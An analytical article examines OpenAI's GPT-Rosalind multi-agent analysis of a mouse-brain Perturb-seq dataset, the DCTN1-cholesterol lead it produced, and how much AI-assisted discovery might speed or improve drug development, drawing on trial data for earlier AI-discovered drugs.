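The scientists injected 74 young mice with a mixture of modified viruses. Each virus carried a guide for CRISPR, a method of cutting DNA at a chosen place, and each guide targeted one gene. The mixture included four guides per gene, plus hundreds of harmless ones for comparison. The team adjusted the dose to reach as many neurons as possible without giving many of them more than one guide.

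Three to four weeks later, the team removed the brains and measured the RNA in about 7.7 million cell nuclei. The measurements showed which guide a nucleus had received and which of its genes had become more or less active. A typical gene disruption appeared in about 1,800 nuclei. Researchers call this method Perturb-seq.

For five of the genes, the team compared its results with published data from mice that lacked the same gene. The changes in gene activity agreed moderately to strongly, with correlations from 0.48 to 0.85 (1 would be perfect agreement), so the underlying data look sound, at least for strong effects.

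The experiment was also limited to measuring RNA at one point in time in young animals. The viruses could not easily reach the brain's immune cells. Genes linked to Alzheimer's disease produced very little change. Shi and colleagues attribute this to their focus on neurons, since other brain cells probably contribute to the disease.

That last gap makes OpenAI's publicity look optimistic, because faster analysis cannot recover a signal that the experiment did not pick up. OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data* opens by asking whether scientists could find new clues about Alzheimer's and Parkinson's "in minutes instead of months".

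Scientists from the Allen Institute, one of the April partners, co-wrote the March paper. This links the Institute to the data, but it does not show that the Institute used GPT-Rosalind to analyze them.

### What the agents did in 32 minutes

Some agents examined how the cells had responded to each disruption, while others searched the scientific literature. The system then combined their work into what the researchers call a reasoning atlas, which links genes, cell responses, earlier studies and possible biological mechanisms. 凤凰网's *OpenAI联手PerturbAI* (2026) reported that the partners had worked together for about a year, so a team trying this for the first time should expect it to take much longer than 32 minutes.

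There were exactly 1,946 agents, according to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Analyze Mouse-Brain Data in 32 Minutes, but Leads Need Testing* (2026). If all of them ran for the full 32 minutes, they used about 43 days of agent time (1,946 × 32 minutes). Much of the speed therefore came from running so many copies at once. An organization with a smaller budget could run 100 agents, but the same work might take about 10 hours.

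The researchers estimated that a person would need months to a year to go through the disruptions and the literature one by one. They assumed a reading time for each gene and paper rather than timing anyone doing the work. Going through 1,947 genes would take about three months of full-time work at 15 minutes per gene, or about a year at an hour per gene.

In practice, few laboratories would assign someone to do this. A scientist would probably read about only the 50 genes with the strongest effects. Compared with that, the agents might save a few weeks of reading, and the larger benefit would be that they had also looked at the other 1,897 genes.

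The study also compared the large multi-agent system with a single agent. On the largest task, the multi-agent system cited more than 700 sources and the single agent cited 11. Experts read 20 matched pairs of reports without knowing which system had written each one. They preferred the multi-agent system's report in 45 of 60 judgments and the single agent's in 10, with 5 ties.

That is a clear preference, even allowing for several judgments of the same pair, but it doesn't measure how often the explanations were right. The experts rated qualities such as novelty and how well the evidence supported the report, and a report can do well on these and still propose a mechanism that fails in the laboratory. A better test would be to run experiments on 20 of the proposed explanations and 20 from a scientist working in the usual way.

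### A possible link between DCTN1 and cholesterol

One of the leads concerns DCTN1, a gene for part of the machinery that carries cargo along a cell's internal tracks. Neurons depend on this transport because their branches can be very long. Mutations in the gene cause Perry syndrome, a rare inherited disease with symptoms like those of Parkinson's.

When the gene was inactive, the genes that make cholesterol became more active, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind Finds Mouse-Brain Research Leads in 32 Minutes* (2026). GPT-Rosalind generated the hypothesis that a problem with cholesterol transport might help explain the damage to neurons.

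A cell makes more cholesterol when a sensor in one of its compartments detects too little. If transport fails, cholesterol could build up elsewhere in the cell and never reach that compartment, so the sensor would detect a shortage and the cell would make still more. This chain of events is biologically plausible, but the experiment measured only the RNA at the end of it, not where the cholesterol was.

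There are other explanations. Shi and colleagues also found changes in cholesterol-making genes after disrupting *Tsc1* and *Tsc2*, two genes that limit cell growth, so the response is not specific to DCTN1. The mice were only about six weeks old, whereas Perry syndrome usually starts in middle age. Patients also generally have a small change in one copy of the gene, while the CRISPR edits were meant to disable the gene.

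To test the idea, researchers could disrupt DCTN1 in neurons and stain them to see where cholesterol collects. A normal spread of cholesterol would cast serious doubt on the hypothesis. If the cholesterol piled up, they could restore its movement and check whether the neurons survived longer. They would also want to repeat the work in neurons grown from patients' cells.

These tests matter for treatment because a cell with too much cholesterol and a cell that cannot access its own supply may need opposite drugs. Reducing cholesterol production might help the first but harm the second. Even a good result would identify only a possible drug target.

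Sarah Teichmann, a founding co-chair of the Human Cell Atlas, said that AI could help researchers "turn unexpected observations into new questions to test," which is a fair description of the DCTN1 result. OpenAI and PerturbAI next plan to look for drug targets together, using PerturbAI's data from living animals. PerturbAI has also built private atlases for metabolic disease and aging, the Chinese news site ifeng reported.

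### What Novo Nordisk and academic laboratories have reported

Novo Nordisk has said what it wants from GPT-Rosalind but has not published any results. In June, OpenAI wrote that Novo Nordisk was using advanced AI to help researchers analyze complex datasets, find patterns and test hypotheses more quickly. OpenAI used the future tense for GPT-Rosalind, writing that it "will help" teams connect evidence from the literature, genetics, protein structures and experiments.

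Mishal Patel of Novo Nordisk also said that to be useful to researchers, advanced models need trusted scientific data, validated tools and a place in the workflows scientists already use. Improving the model alone would meet none of these needs, and the customer has to do most of the work.

Scripps Research has the best-documented case among academic users, but it had help from OpenAI and a specialist company, so an ordinary university laboratory would be a better guide to what others can expect. Laboratories that joined OpenAI's Academic Plan, which opened in mid-October, had used the model for at most about seven weeks by early December. That is enough time to analyze a dataset, but rarely enough to test a new idea in animals and publish the result.

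| User | Time saved | New hypothesis | Finding confirmed in the laboratory | Drug candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PerturbAI and Scripps Research | Months to a year, estimated rather than timed | Yes, including DCTN1 and cholesterol | None reported | None reported |
| Novo Nordisk | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| The four April partners | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |

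Companies often keep early research secret, so the empty cells do not mean the model has been useless to them. A drug company that found a promising target in May would have good reason not to announce it by December.

### How much time could faster discovery save?

Suppose a drug takes 12 years, within OpenAI's estimate of 10 to 15, with 4 years for discovery and preclinical work and 8 for trials and regulatory review. Cutting the first part by a quarter would save one year, or 8% of the total, and cutting it in half would save two years, or 17%. Even if discovery and preclinical work took no time, trials and review would still take 8 years.

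Saving a quarter of the time would be difficult with a model that does desk work. If reading, planning and data analysis take up a quarter of the four years, GPT-Rosalind would have to eliminate them to save that year. Much of this work also happens while an experiment is running. A scientist who finishes a literature review on Tuesday instead of Friday can't start the next experiment any sooner if the cells won't be ready until the following week.

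In the PerturbAI study, for example, if a project really had to wait six months for someone to read about 1,947 genes, doing that work in 32 minutes would save about 4% of the 12 years. That would help the scientists a lot but get the drug to patients only slightly sooner.

Saving one year is still valuable. Companies usually apply for a patent before human trials begin, and its 20-year term starts when they apply. A year saved after that gives the company roughly another year of sales before competitors can copy the drug, while saving a year before the application gets the drug to patients sooner but does not extend the period of protected sales.

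### How much could better choices save?

Better decisions could be worth more than faster ones. If better targets raised the share of drugs that get through trials from 1 in 10 to 1 in 8, a company would need 20% fewer candidates for each approval. With a budget for 40 candidates, it could expect five approvals instead of four.

Avoiding a phase 3 failure would save much more money than avoiding a phase 1 failure. A drug that fails in phase 1 may have cost tens of millions of dollars, while a large phase 3 trial can cost hundreds of millions.

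A model could help reach a success rate of 1 in 8 by rejecting weak projects, and it wouldn't have to be very accurate. Suppose a company has 100 candidates, of which 10 would succeed and 90 would fail, and it asks the model which to drop. The model rejects 27 of the failures (30%) but also one of the successes (10%). That leaves 72 candidates, of which 9 would succeed, or 1 in 8.

However, the company has also rejected a drug that would have worked, and it will never find out which one. It benefits overall only if it spends the savings on new candidates that are about as good as the old ones. The higher success rate doesn't help patients whose disease only that drug would have treated.

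Showing that a model had caused such an improvement would also be very hard. Researchers would need about 2,500 candidates chosen with the model and another 2,500 chosen without it to distinguish a success rate of 12.5% from one of 10% by the usual statistical standards. Even a company with dozens of programs in trials, like Moderna, cannot get enough data from its own approvals, so the early partners will have to rely on earlier results, such as how often a target the model recommends passes its first laboratory test.

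### How AI-discovered drugs have done in trials

Drugs from earlier AI systems offer some evidence. Jayatunga and colleagues reviewed them in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024). In phase 1, 21 of 24 succeeded, which is above the industry's usual rate. In phase 2, 4 of 10 succeeded, which is about normal, but with only ten drugs the true rate could be from about 12% to 74%.

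The phase 1 result suggests that AI can help chemists make molecules with drug-like properties. A wrong idea about the disease usually shows up in phase 2, and phase 2 results so far give no sign that AI helps companies choose better targets.

Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, is one of the most encouraging cases because AI helped to choose the target as well as design the molecule. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. In a phase 2 trial with 71 patients, published in 2025, those on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 milliliters more air after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 milliliters less. The trial was small and short, and it mainly tested safety.

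Other drugs have done worse, such as REC-994, a drug for a disorder of the brain's blood vessels. The company Recursion dropped it in 2025 because longer follow-up did not confirm early signs of benefit.

Axios reported in April 2026 that no drug created entirely by AI had passed phase 3. Zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug now owned by Takeda, came close. Its developers found the molecule with the help of physics simulations and machine learning, and Takeda announced in December 2025 that it had succeeded in two phase 3 trials. But people did much of the design. The drug also acts on TYK2, a target that another approved psoriasis drug had already shown to work, so its success is almost no evidence that computers can pick a better target, though it is good evidence that they can help make a better molecule.

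None of these drugs came from GPT-Rosalind. Under the four-year assumption above, a drug for a target that one of its users chose in April 2026 would reach its first human trial around 2030.

### Are trials the bottleneck?

Many researchers doubt that better early research can speed up medicine much, because the slowest steps come later. Researchers running a trial have to recruit patients, treat them and wait to see what happens. If a drug is meant to prevent heart attacks over several years, the trial will take several years, however quickly someone chose the drug's target. A large number of new candidates could even cause delays if they all competed for the same patients and trial sites.

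Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrasts biology with mathematics, where a computer can often check a proposed solution at once and at almost no cost, so an AI system can try a huge number and keep the best. A biomedical test is slow and expensive, and it may give only part of the answer. Laboratories have later confirmed findings from several AI systems, but Zitnik considers the evidence for the whole cycle, from hypothesis to experiment to a better hypothesis, still often anecdotal.

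The PerturbAI study is a small-scale example of the problem. The agents could produce hundreds of leads in an afternoon, but a laboratory might need months to test one of them in mice. Scientists therefore have to choose which leads to test, and a longer list helps only if the leads are ranked well.

The usual reply is that trials are so costly largely because most of them test drugs that don't work, and companies choose those drugs years earlier. There is good evidence for this. In *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (2024), Minikel and colleagues found that drugs whose targets had support from human genetics were 2.6 times as likely to get from phase 1 to approval as those without it. That genetic evidence was available before the trials, or could have been.

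Better choices can also make trials shorter. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. A team that knows which patients are likely to respond can get a similar benefit by enrolling only them. Recruiting 250 people instead of 1,000 could save a year or more, although regulators may still want a larger trial to look for rare side effects.

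The reply is convincing about the value of good targets, but less convincing about GPT-Rosalind. Amgen and other large companies already look for genetic evidence, and a model cannot create such evidence where no one has studied enough patients. It can find evidence that a team missed or detect conflicting results. Only the companies can measure how often that changes a decision, by recording what they would have chosen without the model.

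Even if the bottleneck argument is right, AI could also save time in the later stages, where much of the delay comes from paperwork and coordination. In the 12-year example, cutting one-eighth from the last 8 years would save a year, the same as cutting a quarter from the first 4. OpenAI seems to see an opportunity in these later stages. On October 20, the day before it published the mouse-brain study, it bought Orchestra Bio, whose software helps coordinate drug-development programs, EconoTimes reported.
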